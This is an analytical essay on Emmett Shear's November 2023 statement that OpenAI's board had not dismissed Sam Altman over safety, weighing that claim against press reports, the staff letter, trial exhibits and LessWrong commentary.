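# Emmett Shear's November 2023 statement that OpenAI's board did not remove Sam Altman over safety

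## Altman's removal and the first explanations, 17 to 19 November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman without describing anything he had done. Some employees, investors and journalists concluded that the directors thought he was building powerful AI too fast. Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, contradicted them on 20 November, writing on the social network X that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". Shear held the post for about 72 hours before Altman returned.

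There have been two competing explanations of the dismissal ever since. The safety explanation is that the board removed Altman because it disagreed with him about AI risk, caution or the pace of development. The trust explanation is that it removed him because directors could not rely on what he told them and so could not oversee him. The two can overlap, because directors responsible for safe AI development need truthful reports from the chief executive. If he misled them about safety, both explanations would be partly right.

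### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023), in the technology newsletter Platformer, they had also considered a government project and a venture-backed start-up, and rejected the start-up because they did not want one profit-making company to control the superintelligence they hoped to build. By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and placed it under the nonprofit board's control.

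*OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced unusual terms for this subsidiary. Its first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came before their financial stake, even if they lost all of it. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

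The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Directors of an ordinary company look after its financial backers; those of OpenAI, as *Non-profit motives*, a press article from late November 2023, points out, had the task of representing "humanity". They could hire and fire the chief executive. They decided whether the company had attained AGI, a majority of them could add or remove board members, and they answered to nobody but themselves. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had no seat. (OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Our structure*, a foundation still controls the business but now owns ordinary shares in it alongside Microsoft and other investors.)

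### The announcement of 17 November

The board had six members at the start of that week. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, a majority of the board, signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to exhibits from a later trial reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). These four are called the "prior board" to distinguish them from the directors who took over later that month.

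They told Altman the following afternoon on a video call that did not include Brockman. Almost nobody else knew beforehand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023) that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board made interim chief executive, had heard the night before, and that Microsoft got one minute of warning.

The directors gave their reason publicly the same day, in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023). They wrote that they had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered the board in its responsibilities and that the board no longer had confidence in him. They did not say what he had concealed or misstated, or when, and they did not mention any dispute about safety.

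The board said that OpenAI was structured to advance its mission of making AGI benefit humanity, that the board remained fully committed to that mission, and that new leadership was necessary. It recommended Murati partly because she already led the company's safety work, along with research and product, and had experience in AI governance. None of this accused Altman of carelessness with AI, but readers looking for a motive had one sentence about candour, without details, and several about the mission.

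### Where the safety explanation came from

Sutskever's remarks at a staff meeting after the announcement gave the safety explanation its strongest support. When someone suggested that the removal was a coup, he said he could understand the choice of word but disagreed with it. In his remarks, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the removal "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits everyone. Platformer reported that some employees took him to mean that OpenAI had been developing the technology too quickly.

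Sutskever had not said that. A director who believed the chief executive was misleading the board could have used the same words, since overseeing the company was part of the duty. His listeners probably inferred it from what they knew of him. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. He expected AGI soon and worried a great deal about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. According to Vice, he had reportedly burned a wooden effigy of a dangerous AGI at an offsite meeting for the company's leaders. He had also led the board's push against Altman, as Fortune (2024) reported the following spring.

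Toner's and McCauley's backgrounds also fit the explanation that the board had removed Altman over safety. Both had worked in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many effective altruists work on AI risk, and they had been among the early funders of research into the long-term consequences of AI.

Axios, in *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023), attributed the firing to a "culture clash" over the pace of development, in which Altman wanted to popularise and commercialise generative AI quickly while several directors were deeply worried about what advanced AI might do. Platformer relayed a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in 2022 more because it feared that a rival, Anthropic, was about to release a chatbot than because it was certain ChatGPT would do good. At its developer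 conference on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced custom chatbots called GPTs, a step towards AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and their release reportedly infuriated Sutskever.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came out of deep disagreements over whether to bring products to market quickly or move cautiously towards AGI. The investor Marc Andreessen started from a quite different position but settled on the same explanation. He spent the weekend on X presenting the dismissal as a victory for "doomers" and "decels", his words for people who fear AI and want to slow it down. As far as his posts show, he had no more information about the vote than anyone else outside the company.

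The reporting establishes that people at the top of OpenAI disagreed about speed and products, but it offers much weaker evidence on whether that disagreement caused the vote. Mowshowitz, who takes existential risk seriously, listed among the known facts that the board felt Altman was moving too quickly and with too little concern for safety. Yet he warned against treating the affair as a simple fight between "doomers" and accelerationists. Altman had told Congress that he took existential risk seriously and had signed a public statement on the danger of human extinction from AI. OpenAI had also spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4.

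Altman's outside ventures could support either the safety explanation or the trust explanation, which made the two hard to separate from a distance. He was seeking billions of dollars for a new company to make AI chips. More chips could speed up AI development, which is a safety problem for a board with a duty to be cautious. Platformer noted this conflict and also raised the question of what Altman had told the board about his plans, and when. If he had not told directors about them, the chip company would be evidence for the trust explanation.

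### The Lightcap memo

Less than two days before Shear's post, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had already told staff that safety was not the reason for Altman's removal. Axios printed his memo of Saturday 18 November in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that he and his colleagues had held several conversations with the board. He stated "definitively" that neither wrongdoing nor the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" had prompted the board's decision. He attributed the decision to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

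The memo is evidence against the safety explanation, but weaker evidence than it first appears. Lightcap was not a director, and the dismissal had surprised him. He was reporting what directors had told him and his colleagues while both sides were still negotiating. He also needed to calm worried staff, and in the same message he assured them that Microsoft remained committed.

Lightcap's wording was also narrow. He said the removal was not a response to the company's safety *practices*, which most naturally means that nobody had found a breach or a scandal. He did not address whether directors who had no complaint about those practices might still have thought that Altman was pushing towards AGI too fast. His phrase "breakdown in communication" was milder than the board's charge that Altman had lacked candour, because a breakdown can be nobody's fault. Platformer complained that the official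 statements, including Shear's, all but exonerated Altman, and that "unspecified miscommunications" did not adequately explain a dismissal on this scale.

### Emmett Shear and his views on AI

Shear came to OpenAI from consumer internet companies. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he was in the first class of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator in 2005, and co-founded the video site Justin.tv in 2006 and its video game streaming spin-off, Twitch, in 2011. Amazon bought Twitch for $970 million in 2014, and Shear resigned as its head in March 2023. He was also a part-time partner at Y Combinator, where Altman had once been president. He had been working on AI on the side, and said in Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023) that he had been consulting for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

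On a podcast called The Logan Bartlett Show in June 2023, Shear put the "probability of doom" from AI at between 5 and 50 per cent, according to *OpenAI's New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*, a Futurism article reposted by AIPressRoom. He accepted the reasoning that leads Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, to conclude that it will kill everyone, but he did not share Yudkowsky's certainty. Shear feared an AI that could design a better AI, which could then improve itself until people had no hope of controlling it. In remarks quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023), he told Bartlett that "intelligence is power" and that humans dominate the planet because they are smarter than the other animals. Elsewhere he called AI a "universe-destroying bomb", according to *OpenAI's new 'super opinionated' CEO Emmett Shear*, a Bloomberg report in the South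 China Morning Post.

Shear wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. In a September 2023 post, one of several that Vice collected, he wrote that if the current speed was 10, a pause would mean 0, and "we should aim for a 1-2 instead". He called himself a "doomer" there, but also an enthusiast for faster progress in every technology except human-level AI.

Shear thought large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were still well short of human intelligence, as he explained to Shreeda Segan in *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars* after he left OpenAI. He told Mercury in December 2023 that he was "not that into slowing down right now", because the time to pause would be when AI was close to human level. He put the chance of things going wrong at that point at 1 to 50 per cent. This was a softer position than the one in his September post. Someone with these views could fear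 AGI and still be willing to run a company that sold chatbots.

Shear's views on AI risk make his denial more credible. Someone who dismissed AI risk would have wanted to deny a safety motive whether or not there was one, so few people would have learned much from that person's denial. Shear was more likely to approve of directors who had acted to slow OpenAI down, so he had less reason to deny that they had done so. He also knew the subject well enough to recognise a dispute about safety if the directors described one.

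Shear's history makes his denial better evidence than an AI-risk sceptic's would have been, but he still had something to gain if people believed it. He was taking over a company whose staff, customers and largest investor needed to hear that it would go on selling its products. People who worried about existential risk had a further motive to deny that safety was the reason, because Mowshowitz recorded talk among investors and founders that the affair would permanently discredit every concern about AI safety.

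### The failed talks of 19 November

The job was open because negotiations to bring Altman back had collapsed. Investors and senior staff had pressed for his return all weekend. Murati and other executives wanted the directors to resign as part of a deal, and Fortune (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would join a new board. The directors had reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but they then let two deadlines pass, at 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and on Sunday. The two sides could not agree on who would replace the directors, or on whether the directors would issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing, which could have exposed them to legal risk after their Friday announcement.

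On Sunday Altman visited the office and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's pass. Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman, while the directors looked for another chief executive. In text messages that Field quotes from the trial exhibits, Murati told Altman that the board had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive and that it wanted a replacement that night. When he asked who, she answered, "New guy is rando twitch guy".

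That evening the prior board defended its decision in a memo to staff signed by all four directors. The New York Times saw the memo, and the Deccan Herald carried its report as *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023). "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", the directors wrote, had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required. The memo gave the same explanation as Friday's statement, that the board could not trust Altman, in plainer terms, and again cited no incident to support it. Murati relayed a blunter explanation in her texts to Altman, telling him that the directors just did not want his "hand on agi". The phrase is hers, and it could reflect concern about either safety or trust, because a board might want to keep AGI away from a man it thought reckless or from one it could not believe.

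Sutskever told staff on Sunday night that Altman would not return and that Shear would take over, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023). Murati had been interim chief executive for two days.

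## Shear's post and his three days in office, 20 to 22 November 2023

Shear published his statement at about 1 a.m. in California on Monday 20 November, a few hours after taking the job. An hour earlier, Satya Nadella had written in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that he looked forward to getting to know Shear, and that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. OpenAI's staff could now follow Altman to Microsoft, and Shear had to persuade them to stay.

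### The post and the 30-day plan

Shear began his post by saying that he had got the call that day and accepted after talking to his family and thinking about it for "just a few hours". He had left Twitch after the birth of his son, by then nine months old, and had been happily avoiding full-time work. He took the job because he believed OpenAI was one of the most important companies in existence and felt a duty to help if he could. He said he had spent the rest of the day talking to the board, a few major partners and some employees, but did not mention talking to Altman.

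He then wrote that the board, which had just hired him, had "handled very badly" the process and communications around the removal, and that this had seriously damaged trust. He did not say that the decision itself was wrong, so he could agree with angry employees about the directors' conduct that weekend while leaving open whether they had good grounds for removing Altman.

His plan for the next 30 days had three points:

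1. Hire an independent investigator to look into "the entire process leading up to this point" and write a full report.
2. Keep talking to as many employees, partners, investors and customers as possible, take notes, and share the main lessons.
3. Rebuild the management team after the recent departures, so that it could deliver results for customers.

Shear promised to change the organisation depending on what he learned, "up to and including pushing strongly for significant governance changes if necessary". He could only push for such changes because only the directors could change the board. He added that some problems would probably take longer than a month to fix.

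A few paragraphs later, Shear wrote that he had already checked why the board acted, but the investigation had a different subject. He could ask the directors for their reasons in a phone call. Finding out whether those reasons were accurate, and how a "deliberative review process" had ended in a walkout, would take someone with access to documents and witnesses. The investigator's remit, as Shear worded it, covered the directors' behaviour as much as Altman's.

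The plan did not address AI risk. Shear had called for a sharp slowdown two months earlier, but he now promised to serve customers well and did not mention slowing research or delaying products. He answered "It's important" when someone under the post asked him to restate his position on AI safety.

### What the postscript claimed

Shear added the sentence about safety in a second postscript, which Axios reprinted in *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). Its three sentences make four claims, which are not equally well supported.

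Shear wrote that he had "checked on the reasoning behind the change" before he took the job. By his own account, he had a few hours at most to do this. He did not say whom he asked, but it was presumably the directors, since he had written that the board "shared the situation" when it made the offer. He did not mention seeing any documents. The check therefore gave him the directors' own explanation of their motives, when they badly needed him to accept the job.

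His second claim was that the board did not remove Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". Readers soon noticed that the word "specific" narrows this denial. His third claim, that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that", sounds much broader, but "that" refers back to a specific disagreement on safety. It is therefore unclear whether Shear meant that safety had played no part at all or only that no particular safety dispute had led to the vote.

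The last claim was indirect. Shear wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models". This answered the fear that the directors meant to shut the products down. It is weak evidence about why they had removed Altman on Friday. They could have approved of selling ChatGPT and still thought that Altman was rushing, or they could have decided over the weekend that they had no choice but to support commercialization. It does count against the cruder versions of the safety explanation, in which the board dismissed Altman to stop OpenAI from selling AI.

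Shear never said what the board's reasoning was. Several people asked him under the post, including one who wrote, "What was it then?" The press still treated the matter as closed. Business Today's *OpenAi In 'Intense Discussions' To Unify Company* carried a Reuters report that he had "moved quickly to dismiss speculation" about a dispute over the safety of powerful AI models.

Other reporting that day made Shear's denial harder to accept in full. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, a person familiar with the board's deliberations said that Shear had won the directors over because he recognised the threats AI presents. The directors had also approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which was known for its concern with safety, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined.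 The directors clearly wanted a cautious successor, which suggests that safety mattered to them. That preference does not establish why they dismissed Altman, since a board that had lost trust in its chief executive would still look for a replacement who shared its mission.

### The staff letter

Employees responded to Shear's plan within hours by threatening to leave. In a letter to the board, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full, they wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had jeopardised their work, and that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. Unless every director resigned and the company reinstated both men, they might accept Microsoft's offer of jobs for all OpenAI employees. They called for new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman. They also complained that the board had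 replaced Murati as interim chief executive, but did not mention Shear by name.

The letter had 505 signatures at first, out of about 770 employees. By the end of Monday it had 747, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Murati signed first, Lightcap second and Sutskever twelfth. Sutskever had posted that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, "Ilya signed our petition", in a message Field quotes from the trial exhibits. She thought the board was close to resigning.

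The employees' complaint about evidence is the most useful passage on the question of motive. The signatories wrote that OpenAI's leaders had listened to the directors' concerns and asked many times for specific facts, but that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". Shear had taken office relying on what the same directors told him.

Business Insider reported that Sutskever had passed on to staff two examples of Altman's lack of candour. Altman was said to have given two people at OpenAI the same project, and to have given two board members different opinions of the same employee. Neither example concerns AI risk, so both fit what Shear had written. They were also far too slight to explain why a board would dismiss the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, and employees who heard them could reasonably conclude that the directors had no case or were hiding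 their real reasons.

The directors may have stayed silent to hide a source. In *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that the board felt it could not reveal that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence of his management failings. The blog manton (2025) quoted the passage before the book was published. The board had counted on Murati to calm employees while it looked for a permanent chief executive. Instead she was leading the revolt, and her name was at the top of a letter complaining that the board had produced no evidence. If Hagey is right, we can infer little from the directors' silence about whether their reasons were good.

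One line in the letter gave people who already suspected a safety motive a reason to keep believing in it. According to the signatories, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". To those people, this meant that the board would rather have no OpenAI than a dangerous one. It could also have been a literal reading of the nonprofit's duty to humanity. The quotation comes from the directors' opponents, without context, and it concerns the possible consequences of the dismissal, which may have had little to do with the reasons for it.

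### The reported ultimatum

Shear's position was weak by Monday afternoon. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had called on him to quit, and other investors were looking into legal action against the board. That night Anna Makanju, the company's vice-president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that management was in "intense discussions" with Altman, Shear and the board, but that there would be no final answer that evening.

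On Tuesday, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) seemed to contradict the postscript. It cited people familiar with the matter, who said that the board had left even Shear "in the dark". He had told people close to OpenAI that he did not plan to stay if the board could not "clearly communicate to him in writing its reasoning" for dismissing Altman. The Irish Times' *Sam Altman, OpenAI board open talks on his possible return* (2023) carried the same wording.

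Other outlets soon changed Bloomberg's account. The Deccan Herald published a Reuters summary that said Shear would leave if the board could not clearly convey its reason for firing Altman, but did not mention writing. Horetski's *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*, on the gaming and entertainment site Dexerto, quoted Bloomberg's sentence without the words "in writing" and said Shear might leave unless the board could show evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* said he was threatening to quit if the board did not tell him why it had fired Altman, and inferred that he had accepted the job "completely ignorant" of the company's biggest problem.

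These are different demands. A chief executive who asks for reasons in writing may already have heard them, and may want the directors to commit to one version that he can show to staff or an investigator. Someone who asks for the reasons themselves has presumably not heard them, or has heard only generalities. A demand for evidence of wrongdoing assumes that the board had accused Altman of wrongdoing, but Lightcap had told staff on Saturday that the decision was not a response to malfeasance. Only the first demand is easy to reconcile with Shear's statement that he had checked the reasoning, and it is the one Bloomberg reported.

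"In the dark" is more awkward for Shear because it suggests that the directors had told him very little. He might have heard on Sunday that Altman had not been candid, taken this to be "completely different" from a safety dispute, and then found that nobody would give him details. AI-risk writers argued for weeks over what he had been told. Bloomberg's account is weak evidence either way, because its anonymous sources were describing private remarks and the story appeared during a negotiation in which any sign that Shear might quit put more pressure on the directors.

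### The settlement and Shear's closing post

Shear spent Tuesday 21 November negotiating Altman's return. The directors had largely refused to deal with Altman until Monday. According to Bloomberg, Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, represented Altman in the talks, Shear represented D'Angelo and the rest of the board, and Taylor acted as a more neutral mediator. If the report of Shear's ultimatum was correct, the directors had still not given him a written explanation of why they had removed Altman.

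Court exhibits made public in 2026 add some detail, mostly about people other than Shear. They come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The technology news site GeekWire described a text thread from that Tuesday among Altman, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Altman reported a "positive update, ish" while Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Meanwhile, Altman and the Microsoft executives discussed possible board members, and Nadella and Scott rejected some outright.

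Microsoft had a lot of leverage. Over the weekend, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to take in Altman's team, and Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that absorbing OpenAI's staff would have cost roughly $25 billion. Shear could not match that. If the talks failed, he would be running a company with almost no employees.

Altman then proposed a board of three: Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only existing member who would stay. Altman would be chief executive again, without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his firing. Smith thought Summers too unpredictable to be trusted with Altman's future, but Altman was willing to accept him, and OpenAI announced the deal that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, noted that Altman came back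 facing an internal investigation into his conduct. An inquiry had been the first point of Shear's plan, but a board whose members Altman had helped to choose would now run it.

Safety seems to have mattered little in the choice of directors. GeekWire reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Nadella at the trial why none of the people he had suggested came from a safety background, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He had wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. His opinion is weak evidence of the prior board's motives, however, because he also testified that nobody had given him any particular reason for the dismissal apart from the board's public charge about candour.

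Shear announced his departure on X on Tuesday night. He wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after about 72 very intense hours of work, and that he had not been sure on arrival what the right path would be. Chloe Taylor (2023), in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*, reproduced the post and noted that he had changed his profile to "Interim ex-CEO of OpenAI". Gizmodo put his tenure at 55 hours and 32 minutes and asked what he had done to call himself "part of the solution". As far as the reporting shows, he carried messages and terms between Altman's side and directors who had until then barely spoken to it.

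He also called the outcome "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". He did not explain what he meant by safety, but if he meant AI safety, he was probably comparing Altman's return with the most likely alternative, in which nearly everyone at OpenAI moved to Microsoft and no nonprofit board oversaw their work. The research firm SemiAnalysis had warned of this on Monday in a note quoted by Business Today, arguing that any attempt by the board to slow AI down had backfired and left the largest corporations in charge. If so, Shear could have preferred to have Altman at OpenAI even if he thought him reckless, so his praise for the settlement is weak evidence for what he had written about the board's motives two days before.

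## How LessWrong readers and Zvi Mowshowitz read the statement, November and December 2023

LessWrong is an online forum whose members write about reasoning and AI risk, and the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also publishes his posts there. Much of the argument over Shear's postscript took place in the comments under those posts. Among the many commenters who shared the prior board's fear of existential risk, some favoured the safety explanation, but others thought the dispute had been about something else.

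### The argument from "specific"

The argument began over Sutskever's change of mind. He had helped to remove Altman on Friday and publicly regretted it on Monday. One reader thought this made sense if he had acted for the sake of safety, because bringing Altman back became the safer outcome once Altman and most of the staff seemed about to leave for Microsoft, where OpenAI's charter would not bind them. Shear's denial conflicted with this explanation, but another reader listed ways it could still be right. Shear might have lied, or the directors might have lied to him. Different directors might have had different motives. Or they might have removed Altman over a general disagreement that affected safety, since Shear had ruled out only a "specific" one.

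Another commenter turned this last possibility into an argument:

1. Shear was saying exactly as much as he could say in public, so every qualifier in the sentence mattered.
2. If the removal had had nothing to do with safety, he would have said that, without the word "specific".
3. He put the word in, so he could not truthfully make the broader denial.
4. Safety therefore played some part in the removal.

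People often read qualifiers this way. If a company announces that it did not dismiss a manager over any specific complaint, listeners will suspect that there were general complaints. But the argument assumes that Shear chose the word "specific" deliberately, and one reply disputed this, saying that he was probably short of sleep and in a hurry, and so could have added a word he did not need. The circumstances support this reply. He posted at about 1 a.m., hours after taking over a company in revolt, and many people write "any specific" when they mean "any". He also put asterisks round "not" to stress it, which would be odd in a sentence he was carefully hedging.

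A second critic doubted that the board had chosen its words carefully, since it had given no context to its staff or its largest investor. The commenter pointed out that Shear, who was not a director, had written the sentence. The critic conceded the point and said Shear could be expected to be "as exact as humanly possible". But if the directors had misled Shear or told him only part of the story, his choice of "specific" is evidence of what he had heard, not of why they voted.

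Shear's next clause is a bigger problem for the argument. He called the board's reasoning "completely different from that", and if he chose every qualifier with care, that includes "completely". A general disagreement about safety is not completely different from a specific one, so Shear would probably not have used the phrase if the directors had told him that they thought Altman was reckless but could not name a case.

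Few reasons for the removal fit a strict reading of both clauses. One that does is that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them, and thought a board responsible for a dangerous technology could not accept such doubts. They would then have removed him because they had lost trust in him, and safety would explain why trust mattered so much to them.

The commenter also inferred from the directors' silence that they presumably had a reason that would not win back the departing employees, perhaps a worry that the Superalignment team shared and the rest of the company did not. As evidence, the commenter noted that most of that team had not signed the staff letter at first. That soon changed. Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, signed the letter, and Mowshowitz recorded that Leike called on the board to resign. By Monday night only about two dozen people in the whole company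 had not signed. Both men may still have agreed with the board about Altman. One reader suggested that they were giving in because the alternative, a new OpenAI inside Microsoft, was worse.

### What the directors told Shear

Bloomberg's report that Shear was "in the dark" made the close reading harder to defend, because he could not have worded his statement to fit a reason he did not know. One participant in the thread took the report as evidence that the directors had not told him the reason, but suspected from the phrase "in writing" that he might have heard it in conversation.

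The matter came up again when the blogger Scott Alexander, replying to gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had written a long account of the affair, asked why the directors would not tell anyone, including Shear, the full story. "How do you know they didn't?" gwern answered, saying that they had refused Shear only a *written* explanation. gwern also asked why, if Shear was so unconvinced, he had negotiated only for an independent investigation, apart from the new board. Shear's later posts did not sound to gwern like those of someone who had learned the inside story, found nothing in it and come away disgusted.

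These two pieces of circumstantial evidence are weak. Shear promised an investigation in his first post, before he could have learned much. A chief executive who doubted the directors' reasons would also want an investigation at least as much as one who believed them. His mild tone afterwards may have been tact towards people he had just represented in a negotiation.

A user called faul_sname made a better argument from the wording of the press reports. One article had said that Shear was unable to get "written documentation of the board's detailed reasoning", and faul_sname thought the reporters would not have included the word "written" if he had got no information at all. This is like the argument from the word "specific" in Shear's statement, but somewhat more convincing, because journalists usually have more time to check their wording than Shear had at 1 a.m. The word "detailed" could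 also matter. Shear may have heard an outline of the directors' reasons on Sunday and still have lacked the particulars on Tuesday, which would reconcile his claim to have "checked on the reasoning" with the report that he was uninformed.

Alexander's question about motive remained open. One reader suggested that the directors had agreed on the dismissal for different reasons and could not afterwards agree on a shared account. This would explain why they put nothing in writing. It would also weaken Shear's statement without making it dishonest. He wrote as if the board had a single line of reasoning, but he could have accurately reported what one or two directors told him while another had voted out of fear about AGI.

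### Mowshowitz's two posts

In his first post, on 20 November, Mowshowitz quoted Shear's postscript in full and did not dispute it. He did not support the safety explanation, though he counted the board's worries about Altman's speed and attitude to safety among the known facts. Shear's statement is compatible with those worries, since directors can have them for months and then dismiss someone for another reason. But a LessWrong reader asked whether anyone had proof that the board was unhappy about speed or safety, having seen "basically nothing concrete".

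Mowshowitz also thought highly of Shear. He wrote that he could not think of a clearly better choice if the board needed an outsider who took existential risk seriously.

In his second post, published on 22 November after the settlement, he described the affair as a fight for control of OpenAI that Altman had started. The New York Times had reported the day before that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board. In October, she and her colleagues Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels had published a paper on how governments and AI companies signal their intentions. They credited Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and wrote that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting".

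Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner, and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her. Mowshowitz thought the paper was trivial and the rebuke a pretext for removing her. He presumed that Altman would have reshaped the rest of the board once she was gone. In his reading, the directors' only real power was to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it while they still had the votes.

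This is closer to the trust explanation than to the safety explanation, but Mowshowitz still gave safety a role. He wrote that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo wanted a more cautious company than Altman did, and he listed decisions they could have seen as contrary to the mission. These included the chip venture, price cuts that added to the AI boom, and reported lobbying against meaningful requirements for the most general AI models in the European Union's AI Act. He thought the two sides fought over control because they would have used it differently. He also said that nobody outside knew what finally made the directors act.

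Several readers found Mowshowitz's account too neat. One asked why the four-to-two majority could not have removed Altman from the board but kept him as chief executive, appointed more allies, or publicly backed Toner. Another replied that Altman would have kept trying to take control while chief executive, and that the majority depended on Sutskever, who changed sides within three days. A third objected that Mowshowitz had presented an inference as an observation when he wrote that Altman had started the fight, because even the participants might not know who had.

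Mowshowitz wrote that Shear was the board's third choice, after Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI, and that even he "couldn't get a full explanation". In Mowshowitz's account, Shear's threat to leave without one did much to make the compromise possible. Mowshowitz took Shear's approval of the settlement as "strong evidence it was the least bad option", including for safety. In a later post, *OpenAI 10 Reflections*, he called Shear "very willing to facilitate Altman's return".

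That gives Shear's approval too much weight. He feared AI and had seen the negotiations from the inside, so his opinion deserved attention. But he had helped arrange the deal he was praising, and by Mowshowitz's account he had never heard the full case against Altman, so he could not know how dangerous Altman's return might be. His approval is better evidence that the alternatives remaining by Tuesday night were bad.

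### gwern on the struggle for the board

In comments he kept updating through November and December, gwern gave a more exact sequence of events. Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left during 2023. The remaining six were evenly divided, with Altman, Brockman and, as Altman believed, Sutskever on one side, so neither side could appoint replacements. If Altman could remove Toner, he could fill the empty seats with people of his choice and control the board for good. But he was wrong about Sutskever, who gave the other three directors a majority.

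Alexander thought this didn't explain why the directors acted so abruptly. If the board was split three to three, a vote to remove Toner would presumably have failed, and Sutskever's secret support made her safer still. In gwern's view, Altman would never have called a vote, because that would have shown everyone he was fighting his own board. Instead, gwern thought, he would have pressured Toner until she resigned, perhaps by starting a press scandal about her paper, which he could have done at any time. On this account, the directors had less time than one would expect from the board's even split.

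Gwern argued that a Slack conversation explained the timing of the dismissal. The Wall Street Journal had reported that two days before the removal, OpenAI executives were discussing their worry that the press would portray the company as a group of effective altruists. One of them wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its independence. Sutskever was in the channel. According to gwern, he realised there that the campaign against Toner was about her ties to effective altruism and that Altman had not been honest with the board about this. Gwern took this to be the lack of candour, which the directors could finally prove because it was in writing.

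Gwern also used the date, 15 November, to argue against a popular rival theory that an internal research advance called Q* had frightened the directors. Unless something related to Q* had also happened that day, there was nothing left for Q* to explain.

Much of this was guesswork. The Journal had reported the conversation and Sutskever's presence in the channel, but gwern inferred what Sutskever concluded from it. Later reports also cast doubt on the chronology. In December, Time cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that the attempt to remove Toner had not prompted the dismissal, though it was one of several incidents that convinced the directors they could not trust Altman. On Christmas Eve, the Journal reported that in early October Sutskever had recommended firing Altman and given about 20 examples of him misleading executives. If so, Sutskever had turned against Altman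 well before 15 November, and gwern's argument against Q*, which relied on that date, loses its force. gwern accepted that the Slack conversation might have mattered less than he had thought.

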